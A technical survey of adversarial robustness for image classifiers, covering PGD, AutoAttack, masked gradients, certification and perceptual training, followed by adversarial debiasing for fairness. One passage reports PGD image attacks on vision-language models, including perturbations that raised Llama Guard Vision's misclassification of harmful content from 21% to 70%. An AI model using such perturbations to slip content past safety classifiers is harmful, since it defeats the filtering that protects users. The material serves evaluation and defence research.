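*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, and that the best models were often very large ones from industrial labs. In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench was still a 2024 model trained with 300 million synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under attack. The ordinary network listed for comparison scored 94.78% and 0.0%. On CIFAR-100, the top entry scored 75.22% and 42.66%.

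Wu and colleagues report higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the listed leader, with 95.76% on ordinary images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. Their model was not on the April list. It was larger than the one in their other tests, and they trained it for 10,000 passes through the data.

Bartoldson and colleagues built the RobustBench leader, but in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* they doubt that more computation alone will bring large gains. They fitted curves to the results of models of different sizes, and the curves predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer matched their original labels. The perturbation set at 8/255 therefore includes some changes that alter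 what the picture shows, and a perfect score would require giving some images labels that people would reject.

### What "guaranteed robustness" meant

Mądry and colleagues wrote that their results pointed toward models with "guaranteed robustness", but a guarantee needs an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, and PGD gives only a lower bound. An upper bound would limit the error rate because, with cross-entropy, a model that gets an example wrong must have given the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss there is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the true worst-case loss averaged 0.07 over a set of images, the adversary could cause errors on at most about 10% of them.

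To close this gap, they relied on an unproven conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would do little better than PGD. If it holds, a model that withstands PGD would also withstand "all current approaches". They compared restricting the attacker to gradient-based methods with the assumption in cryptography that an attacker's computing power is limited.

The prediction has held up fairly well for their own model. They measured 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and the version on RobustBench later scored only slightly lower, 44.04%, under AutoAttack.

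Other defenses have fared worse under new attacks. One entry on RobustBench scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but perturbations made for a different network lowered its accuracy to 64.20%. Another fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when evaluators adapted the attack to an unusual component of the model, so it ranks below the leader despite its higher AutoAttack score. Empirical robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it.

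### Certified robustness

A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated limit changes the model's answer on a particular input. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the answer is correct and has such a proof. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, so no new attack within that limit can reduce it.

One method calculates interval bounds. It starts with the range of values each input can take and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer, up to the output. The answer is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label. For the linear classifier above, this method gives the exact worst-case margin.

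In deeper networks the ranges become too wide because the calculation ignores how the units' values depend on each other. If two units both copy the same pixel and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but the interval bounds run from −2ε to 2ε. Developers can train a network to keep its ranges narrow by minimizing the highest loss that the bounds permit. This replaces the attack in the inner problem with an upper bound on the loss, and it tends to reduce accuracy a lot.

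RobustBench focuses mainly on empirical robustness, but its CIFAR-10 list includes a small network from 2020 whose robust accuracy has a proved lower bound. This bound, its certified accuracy, is 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. However, it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, the lowest figure on the list. The current leader's accuracy under attack is much higher, at 73.71%, but its entry includes no proved lower bound.

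Randomized smoothing takes a different approach and works with large networks. It adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose that label has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

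The proof applies only to the vote over noisy copies, not to a single run of the network. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so developers estimate a lower bound from many noisy copies. The certificate therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. More noise can increase the radius but makes the images harder to classify.

The certified radius also has to cover the attacks being defended against. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than five times the certified radius of 0.32. That certificate covers all maximum-norm attacks only up to a size of about 1.5/255.

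## Testing a perturbation-trained classifier beyond its training attack

A robust accuracy figure describes one attack and one perturbation set. To find out whether the robustness extends any further, a tester can move outward in four steps:

1. Use a stronger attack within the same perturbation set.
2. Raise the limit ε.
3. Switch to another norm.
4. Try changes that no norm describes well, such as rotation, recoloring or fog, and finally unrestricted images, altered in any way that leaves the correct label unchanged.

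The stronger attack comes first because most of the later tests also use gradient search. If that search fails for technical reasons, the scores on those tests will be too high.

### Masked gradients

PGD follows the loss gradient, so it needs a useful one. Suppose a developer rounds each pixel to one of 16 levels before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel then usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. Researchers call this gradient masking. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker may find them another way.

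*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018. Their papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network but did not prove it. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each defense's paper had set.

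They matched each attack to the way the defense hid the gradient. If a defense used a step such as rounding, they ran the network normally, then calculated the gradient as though that step had not happened. If a defense altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Some defenses put the image through a long repeated calculation, which can make gradients shrink toward zero or grow out of control. For those defenses, they used a simpler approximation.

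One of the broken defenses, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly reached 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new attack cut this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoded network had trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

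Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of the PGD-trained network below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. They measured 47% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. Gradient attacks fooled the network on some images, which suggests that its gradients were informative, and Mądry and colleagues had already checked for the usual signs of gradient masking. The only other defense to survive was also a form of adversarial training, but its claimed robustness was much weaker, with 16% accuracy at about half that limit.

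Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, though they caution that these may not catch every case:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack.
- An attack that ignores gradients does better than one that uses them.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search missed.
- A larger limit does not raise the success rate.

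### AutoAttack

Few developers attack their own defense this thoroughly, and PGD's results depend on settings they choose. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and check their progress at set points. If too few recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stalled, they halve the step size and continue from the best image so far. One version maximizes cross-entropy. The other uses a loss based on this ratio:

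$$\frac{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}}-s_{\text{third}}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, and its denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest of all the scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes neither the ratio nor the classifier's answers. With cross-entropy, however, very large scores push the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of the attack but only 41.16% under the ratio version.

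The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. Using different attacks matters because any one of them can fail badly on a particular model. On one classifier, FAB caused no additional errors and left accuracy at its ordinary 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44% and the full set of attacks reduced it to 18.50%.

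Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that do not use randomness. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original test had restarted PGD 180 times. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense. New defenses also need to be tested with adaptive attacks, since attacks designed for particular models have lowered some AutoAttack scores on RobustBench.

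Long PGD runs are another useful check, but they take a lot of computation. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that some images need thousands of steps, and that 1,000 steps on every ImageNet test image take as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training. Their method stops a search when it returns to an earlier image. With a fixed step size, the next step depends only on the current image, so the search would repeat the same loop forever. Stopping there gives exactly the same robust accuracy with up to 96% less computation.

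### A larger limit

Robustness can fall quickly beyond the perturbation limit used in training. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at a limit of 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.47% at that limit and 28.09% at 12/255.

A larger limit also allows changes that hardly affect a person's ability to recognize the image. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, added the same number to every pixel, which makes the whole image lighter or darker. They found that the PGD-trained models that Mądry and colleagues released could do worse than an undefended model under this change. In the digit classifier, the first layer had learned little more than a threshold that blocks changes of up to 0.3, the training limit. A larger shift in brightness can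 push the entire background over that threshold.

Raising the perturbation limit to its maximum tests the attack as well as the model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to alter images given to two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They used both models as released, without adding any adversarial training. LLaVA answered 87.4% of questions correctly with the original images, 79.0% at 8/255, and 51.4% when PGD could give every pixel any value. An attacker with that much freedom could replace the whole picture, so the attack was probably weak, even allowing for some questions being easy to guess.

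The second model, Llama 3.2 Vision, scored 33.0% at 8/255 and 37.4% at 128/255. Sampling error could explain this rise, but the attack should have been clearly more successful at the larger limit. Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama lost less accuracy than LLaVA, especially at large limits, but the attack was too weak for this to be good evidence that Llama is more robust. Llama also scored only 42.8% on the original images, against 75.2% in Meta's own tests, probably because the setups differed.

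Image attacks on such systems can do much more damage. Fox and colleagues cite Meta's test of Llama Guard Vision, which screens images and text for harmful content. In the test, PGD changes of up to 8/255 to the images raised the model's misclassification rate for harmful content from 21% to 70%.

### Another norm

The ℓ₁ norm limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against maximum-norm attacks at 4/255, and it kept 71.0% accuracy under those attacks. When the attacker could choose either the maximum norm or the ℓ₁ norm for each image, accuracy fell to 16.4%.

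They then trained a network on both kinds of attack, using whichever gave the higher loss on each image. It was 61.1% accurate when tested the same way. A network trained only on ℓ₁ attacks was 66.2% accurate against those attacks, and the combined network could have reached the same figure if the two kinds of robustness did not conflict.

Tramèr and Boneh use an artificial problem to show how such a conflict can arise. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that are noise shifted toward the label by a small amount η. Under a maximum-norm limit of 2η, the adversary can reverse the shift in every weak feature but can hardly change the strong one. Under an ℓ₁ limit of 2, it can reverse the strong feature but cannot also change the weak ones. They prove that no classifier can average less than 50% error over the two attacks,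 which is no better than always giving the same answer. The proof does not show that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs, which are more complicated.

On handwritten digits, testing with the second norm also revealed masked gradients. A network trained on maximum-norm, Euclidean and ℓ₁ attacks appeared to resist all three, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. Like the classifier that Galloway and colleagues examined, it had learned a threshold. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and a Euclidean attack can push one of them over the threshold. But the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD never changes it. PGD training can therefore mask gradients itself, although Athalye and colleagues saw no sign of this on CIFAR-10.

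### Rotation, fog and snow

Small rotations and shifts move every pixel's content, which can be a large change in any norm. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker choose between the maximum-norm attack and rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels, and their first CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 8.7%. Training on both kinds of change raised this to 65.7%. But an attacker who combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes reduced the retrained network's accuracy to 56.0%, so training on each kind separately did not fully cover the mixture.

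In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models against eight attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Four of the attacks were new: fog, snow, patterned noise, and changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image. In the snow attack, an optimizer chooses the brightness and direction of the flakes, and light snow chosen this way causes more errors than heavy random snow.

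Fog and pixel changes have no common unit, so Kang and colleagues score a model M against an attack A at six strengths:

$$\text{score}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack. ATA is the best accuracy reached at that strength by training on the attack itself, so a score of 100 means the model does as well as the best one trained on that attack. The table shows the scores of models trained only on maximum-norm attacks, with limits given on the 0–255 pixel scale. The last column is the average over the four new attacks plus an ℓ₁ attack and one that warps the image.

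| Training limit | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score, maximum-norm attack | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training at a limit of 4 tripled the average score on attacks not used in training, so some robustness carries over. Raising the limit beyond 8 improved robustness to the training attack but reduced it for the others. A developer who looked only at the maximum-norm score would choose a limit of 16 and get a model that does worse on both ordinary images and unseen attacks. Casper and colleagues likewise found that norm-bounded training can weaken a model against other attacks.

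Euclidean training did better, with an average of up to 50.7, although it helped little against fog. Training on both norms took twice the computation and reached only 50.9. AugMix, which uses no adversary and instead blends randomly altered copies of each training image, raised the average for an ordinary network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary images. It takes little computation to include as a comparison in any test of this kind.

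### Perceptual adversarial training

Instead of adding attacks one by one, a developer could try to train on every change that people would not notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, did this with an existing measure of visual similarity, LPIPS. It passes two images through a neural network and compares the activations:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

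where φ(x) is the list of activations from all layers, scaled so that no layer dominates because of its size. To check the measure, they showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths, the average distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

Perceptual adversarial training keeps the min-max procedure but limits d, the perceptual distance between the original and altered images, instead of a norm of the change. The adversary maximizes the loss minus a penalty that applies only when d exceeds the limit.

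Laidlaw and colleagues tested the perceptually trained model on ImageNet-100 with five attacks, none of which it had trained on: maximum-norm, Euclidean, JPEG, slight warping and recoloring. An image counted as correct only if the model withstood all five. The model scored 32.5%, more than double the 12.3% of the next best model, which had trained on Euclidean attacks.

The lead was smaller on CIFAR-10, where it was practical to train a stronger competitor. This competitor, trained on all the test attacks using the worst one for each image, scored 21.4%, against 27.8% for the best perceptually trained model. The perceptually trained model took a quarter of the time to train, but classified only 71.6% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 84.0% for the competitor.

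It is also debatable how "unseen" the five attacks were. Dai and colleagues point out that the perceptual set contains a large part of the other perturbation sets. The method may therefore succeed mainly because it trains on a broader set, in which case its success would not show how it handles attacks outside that set, such as a visible sticker. Even attacks limited by perceptual distance remained a problem. The strongest, which measured distance with a different network, reduced the ImageNet-100 model's accuracy to 2.4%.

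### A bound for unforeseen attacks

Dai and colleagues asked how much the loss can rise when the attacker's set T is larger than the training set of changes S. They split the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier g. The variation of h over T is the greatest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images:

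$$\mathcal V(h,T)=\mathbb E\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal V(h,T)$$

Here σ limits how fast g's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. Both sets contain the original image, so L_S is at least the loss on original images. Moving from the original to the worst image in T shifts the features by no more than the variation, and the loss can rise by at most ρσ times that shift.

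Suppose ρσ is 1.5, the loss over S is 0.10 and the variation over T is 0.20. The loss over T is then at most 0.40. Since each misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, the attacker can cause errors on at most 58% of images. If the variation were 0.40, the bound on the loss would be 0.70, which is too high to rule out that the attacker can cause errors on all of them.

To use the bound, a developer must know ρ, σ and the variation over T, which is difficult if the attack is unforeseen. The alternative is a known function that converts variation over S into a limit on variation over T. Dai and colleagues prove that such a function exists for certain linear feature extractors and norm-based sets. For neural networks they have only measurements, in which a linear function bounded the variation of every CIFAR-10 model they checked. Gradient search may also miss the largest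 variation, and an underestimate does not give a valid bound. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

Its main use so far has been to guide training. Dai and colleagues added a penalty on variation over S to ordinary PGD training. The penalty raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy against a combination of maximum-norm, Euclidean, warping and recoloring attacks from 2.48% to 12.59%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 82.83% to 72.91%. With perceptual training at a small limit, the penalty raised accuracy against a similar combination from 2.1% to 24.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by only 1.5 points.

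### How to report a passed test

One successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, but a defender must show that no attack can succeed, as Athalye and colleagues point out. A developer whose classifier passes a test can therefore report only how it performed under the attack used. For example, the RobustBench leader on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 73.71% of test images when AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Its true robust accuracy at that limit may be lower.

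Results for held-out attacks need the same detail, including the strengths tested. The developer should also confirm that nobody used those attacks to train the model or to choose between versions of it. For this reason, Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on their six attacks. A model that does well on all six has resisted fog, snow and four other changes at the strengths tested, but it may still fail when a sticker is added. The developer needs a certificate to claim that no change within a given limit can alter the model's answer.

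## Training a predictor to hide a protected attribute

In adversarial debiasing, what the adversary gets to see depends on the definition of fairness that the developer has chosen.

Let A be the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1 for two groups, Y the true outcome, and Ŷ the model's yes-or-no prediction. In this notation, demographic parity is

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$$

The difference between the two rates is the parity gap. Equality of odds, also called equalized odds, compares only people with the same outcome:

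$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=y)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

A lender satisfies equalized odds by approving good payers at the same rate in every group and bad payers at the same rate in every group. Equality of opportunity is a weaker version that requires equal approval rates for only one outcome, such as repaying the loan.

Deleting the attribute from the data usually achieves neither. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data in which each person has a group, 0 or 1, and a noisy score that averages one point higher in group 1. An ordinary model gave both the score and the group a weight of 0.7. A model without the group could still use the score, which partly reveals the group. After adversarial training for demographic parity, the weights were 0.6 for the score and −0.6 for the group, so the model subtracted group 1's average advantage. This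 requires each person's group as an input at prediction time, which a lender may not have or may not be allowed to use.

### The adversary's inputs and the predictor's update

Zhang and colleagues' adversary receives the predicted probability instead of the final yes or no, because gradients have to pass back through this input to the predictor. For demographic parity, the probability is the adversary's only input. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome. That outcome may itself be correlated with group membership, which the predictor can't change, so training penalizes the predictor only for the information about the group that its output adds. For equality of opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people with the chosen outcome.

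At each step, the adversary adjusts its own weights to lower its loss L_A. The predictor has weights W and a prediction loss L_P, and it moves in the direction opposite to

$$\nabla_W L_P-\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P-\alpha\nabla_W L_A$$

The middle term is the part of the predictor's gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting it stops the predictor from improving in a way that also helps the adversary. The last term moves the weights in a direction that raises the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly it does so.

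Suppose the predictor has two weights, its own gradient is (2, 3), the adversary's is (1, 0), and α is 0.5. The projection is (2, 0), so the formula gives (2, 3) − (2, 0) − (0.5, 0) = (−0.5, 3). The first weight rises, which makes the adversary's task harder, and the second falls, which improves the predictions. Without the projection term, the result would be (1.5, 3), so the first weight would fall and make the adversary's task easier.

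Gradient reversal, the technique from domain adaptation, has no projection term. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_{M}\max_{D}\; L(y,\hat y)-\lambda L(a,\hat a)$$

where M is the main model, D is the adversary, and â is its guess at the attribute a. In the example above, λ would have to be greater than 2 before the first weight moved the right way. Their adversary also reads the model's last hidden layer instead of its output.

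### Results on census income

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on records from the 1994 US census, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained the predictor for equalized odds between women and men. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the counts they published.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
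| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Share predicted to be high earners | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Positive predictions that were correct | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |

The error rates became nearly equal, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. Neither remaining difference is statistically significant. But the test data included only 590 high-earning women, so the false negative rates could still differ by about five percentage points.

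High-earning women gained almost nothing, since the model still missed about 45% of them. The rates for men and women converged because the model now missed more high-earning men. The parity gap fell from 17 points to 10, and equalized odds permits the remaining gap because more men than women in the data had high incomes.

Debiasing also made a positive prediction much less reliable for women than for men. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) cites a theorem by Alexandra Chouldechova that explains why this can happen. If the outcome is more common in one group, a yes-or-no classifier that makes some errors can't satisfy equalized odds and also make its predictions equally reliable for both groups, however it was trained.

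### An adversary on the representation

If the adversary receives only the predictor's output, training protects only that output. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) considers an organization that shares a representation of its data with other companies, which use it to train their own models. Those companies may not care about fairness, or may even want to discriminate, so the adversary has to be given the representation itself.

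With a suitable loss, an optimal adversary given only the prediction (and the outcome, for equalized odds) only measures how unfair that prediction is, so the developer could get the same objective by adding the parity gap directly to the training loss. An adversary given the representation can find differences between groups that the current predictor does not use but a later one might.

Madras and colleagues tested this on the insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over or under 70 as the protected attribute. They learned a representation, froze it, and used it to train new classifiers, with no fairness requirement, for ten other prediction tasks. Of the five methods compared, theirs gave the smallest equalized-odds gap on seven of the ten tasks. An adversary restricted to outputs did about as well as an ordinary fairness penalty. Even the best representation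 was far from fair on some tasks. On one, the differences between the age groups' two error rates added up to 0.44.

### What an optimal adversary would prove

Zhang and colleagues prove that their method achieves demographic parity under certain conditions. The lowest cross-entropy loss any adversary can reach is H(A | Ŷ), the uncertainty about a person's group that remains once the prediction is known. This equals H(A), the uncertainty without the prediction, only if the prediction and the group are independent, which is demographic parity. So if the prediction does not help even the best possible adversary, demographic parity holds. The same argument applies to equalized odds, with H(A | Ŷ, Y) in place of H(A | Ŷ) and H(A | Y) in place of H(A).

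They also need to show that training ends at such a point, so they assume that both models converge and that the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights and concave in the predictor's. They acknowledge that most neural networks do not meet these assumptions, so running the algorithm does not prove that the predictor is fair.

A second result applies to representations that still reveal something. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one set of values. Choosing which representations receive a "yes" means choosing such a set, so no decision can have a parity gap larger than this distance. The distance also determines the best possible balanced accuracy, the average of an adversary's accuracy on the two groups. If R₀ and R₁ are the distributions of the representation in the two groups, then

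$$\text{parity gap}\;\le\; d_{TV}(R_0,R_1)\;=\;2\,\text{BA}^*-1$$

where BA* is the balanced accuracy of the best adversary.

Suppose a representation is a single bit, which equals 1 for 60% of group A and 40% of group B. An adversary guessing the group from this bit has only four fixed rules to choose from. Guessing A for a 1 and B for a 0 is right for 60% of each group. The opposite rule is right for 40% of each group, and always guessing the same group gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. Choosing among these rules at random can't do better than the best of them, so no adversary can exceed a balanced accuracy of 60%.

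The largest possible parity gap for a decision based only on the bit is then 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 0.20. A lender reaches it by approving everyone whose bit is 1, which is 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The bound no longer applies if the lender also looks at the original records.

Cross-entropy makes this leak look smaller than it is. With groups of equal size, an adversary that ignores the bit has a loss of 0.693, and the best adversary has a loss of 0.673. A developer watching the training curve might mistake 0.673 for chance, even though approval rates can differ by 20 points between the groups at that loss.

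### Why a weak adversary certifies nothing

The bound depends on the best possible adversary, which training may not find. The trained adversary's balanced accuracy is therefore only a lower limit on BA*, much as the loss that PGD finds is a lower limit on the true worst-case loss. The gap between the trained adversary's balanced accuracy and BA* can be as large as the measure allows.

Suppose a representation consists of two independent fair bits, and a person belongs to group 1 exactly when the bits differ, so group membership is the exclusive-or of the two bits.

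| First bit | Second bit | Group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both groups, each bit is 1 with probability ½, so the groups have the same average representation, (½, ½). *LEACE* (2023) proves that when the averages are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. Logistic regression is a linear predictor with a convex loss, so a logistic regression adversary can do no better than set its weights to zero, and its loss stays at the chance level of 0.693 however long it trains.

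A network with two hidden units can predict the group perfectly, even though a developer who had used the logistic-regression adversary would have concluded that it was fully hidden. Let s be the sum of the two bits. The first unit outputs s, and the second outputs s − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. The first output minus twice the second is 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ. A later decision-maker could use this rule to approve everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, which would give a parity gap of 1.

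### Choosing and training the adversary

The size of the adversary needed depends on its input. If the prediction and the outcome are both yes or no, only four combinations exist, and the best adversary is a table with four entries. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an adversary with only a few parameters. A hidden layer with hundreds of units can contain far more patterns like the exclusive-or, so an adversary that takes one as input needs more capacity.

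A developer who puts the adversary inside a network must also choose a layer. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) compared three positions in a network that recognizes objects in photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. Placing the adversary at the last convolutional layer worked better than placing it at an earlier layer or on the image itself. The researchers first trained the adversary alone so that its gradients would be informative, and they gave it equal numbers of men and women in every batch.

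An adversary can score well by always guessing the larger group unless its accuracy is balanced across groups. If 90% of the records come from men, always guessing "man" gives 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Madras and colleagues therefore replaced cross-entropy with a loss that averages the adversary's error within each group and then combines those averages. This loss matches the parity bound more closely, although they note that it can be hard to optimize.

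Several adversaries may detect more than one sign of the protected attribute, but only if they rely on different features. Han and colleagues classified the sentiment of tweets written in African American or Standard American English, using dialect as a stand-in for race. In the training data, 80% of the African American English tweets were happy and 80% of the others were sad. The table shows means and standard deviations over ten runs on balanced test data. The gap is the difference between dialects in the share of positive cases the model identified.

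| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| No adversary | 71.6% ± 0.1 | 31.8 ± 0.3 |
| One adversary | 74.3% ± 0.4 | 13.0 ± 3.8 |
| Three adversaries | 74.1% ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 3.5 |
| Three adversaries, penalized for similarity | 74.5% ± 0.3 | 8.4 ± 1.8 |

Three adversaries that differed only in their random starting weights were hardly better than one. Adding a penalty for similar internal representations reduced both the gap and its variation between runs. Using five or eight adversaries helped only slightly more. Accuracy rose in these tests, probably because the model had learned a link between dialect and sentiment that did not hold in the balanced test data.

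The weight of the adversarial term needs tuning as well. Zhao and Gordon varied it on the census income data, training for demographic parity with an adversary on the last hidden layer:

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Men's and women's error rates added | Parity gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
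| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and added less than one point to the overall error. Raising it to 50 added another 3.5 points of error with almost no benefit. In Han and colleagues' experiments, weights above about 16 made the model more biased.

### Why training is unstable

Training can fail to converge even in a very simple case. Suppose the representation is a single number, w for group A and −w for group B, and the adversary multiplies it by u and guesses A if the result is positive. When u and w are both positive, the adversary is always right. The encoder then pushes w below zero, so the adversary is always wrong until it makes u negative too, and the cycle repeats. If the encoder and adversary take gradient steps at the same time, the point (u, w) spirals outward around zero.

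The fair solution is w = 0, which hides the group completely, but the encoder keeps moving w past 0. While the adversary is wrong, its high loss suggests that the group is hidden, although anyone who reversed its guesses would identify every person's group. Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that the adversary's loss is concave, but even in this small game it is convex in w.

When they trained for equalized odds on the census data, their own algorithm at first often produced models that were closer to demographic parity. It worked better when they increased α with the square root of the number of steps and reduced the predictor's step size over time. They still call the method "often touchy", because poor settings make it diverge quickly. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) tried adversarial training on their text classifiers in *BLIND* and found it "highly unstable and impractical". They instead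 gave less weight to training examples that were easy for a second model, which needs no reversed gradients.

A developer should repeat the training with several random seeds and report how much the results vary. New probes may find the attribute in a representation even when the adversary used in training could not, so the adversary's final loss should not be the only evidence that the attribute is hidden.

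### The limit when base rates differ

A group's base rate is the share of its members with a positive outcome. Zhao and Gordon prove that if a predictor satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, however well the predictor is optimized.

In the census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 20% of each group. It must be wrong about at least 11.0% of the men, because it makes too few positive predictions to cover all the high earners, and about at least 8.7% of the women, because it makes too many. These add up to 19.7%, the difference between the base rates, and no other common rate makes the total smaller. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 9.85% or more. If that group is small, its errors may barely raise the overall error rate.

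A parity gap above zero lowers the minimum sum of the two error rates by the size of the gap. At a weight of 5, the gap was 3.2 points, so the error rates had to add up to at least 16.5%. They added up to 29.5%, compared with 27.5% without debiasing. Most of the errors therefore came from the ordinary difficulty of predicting income from these records. The limit would matter more for a nearly perfect predictor.

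The theorem counts every prediction that differs from the recorded outcome as an error. That is reasonable if the outcome is whether someone repaid a loan. But if the outcome is whether a manager hired someone, and the manager discriminated, the developer may want some of the predictions that the theorem counts as errors.

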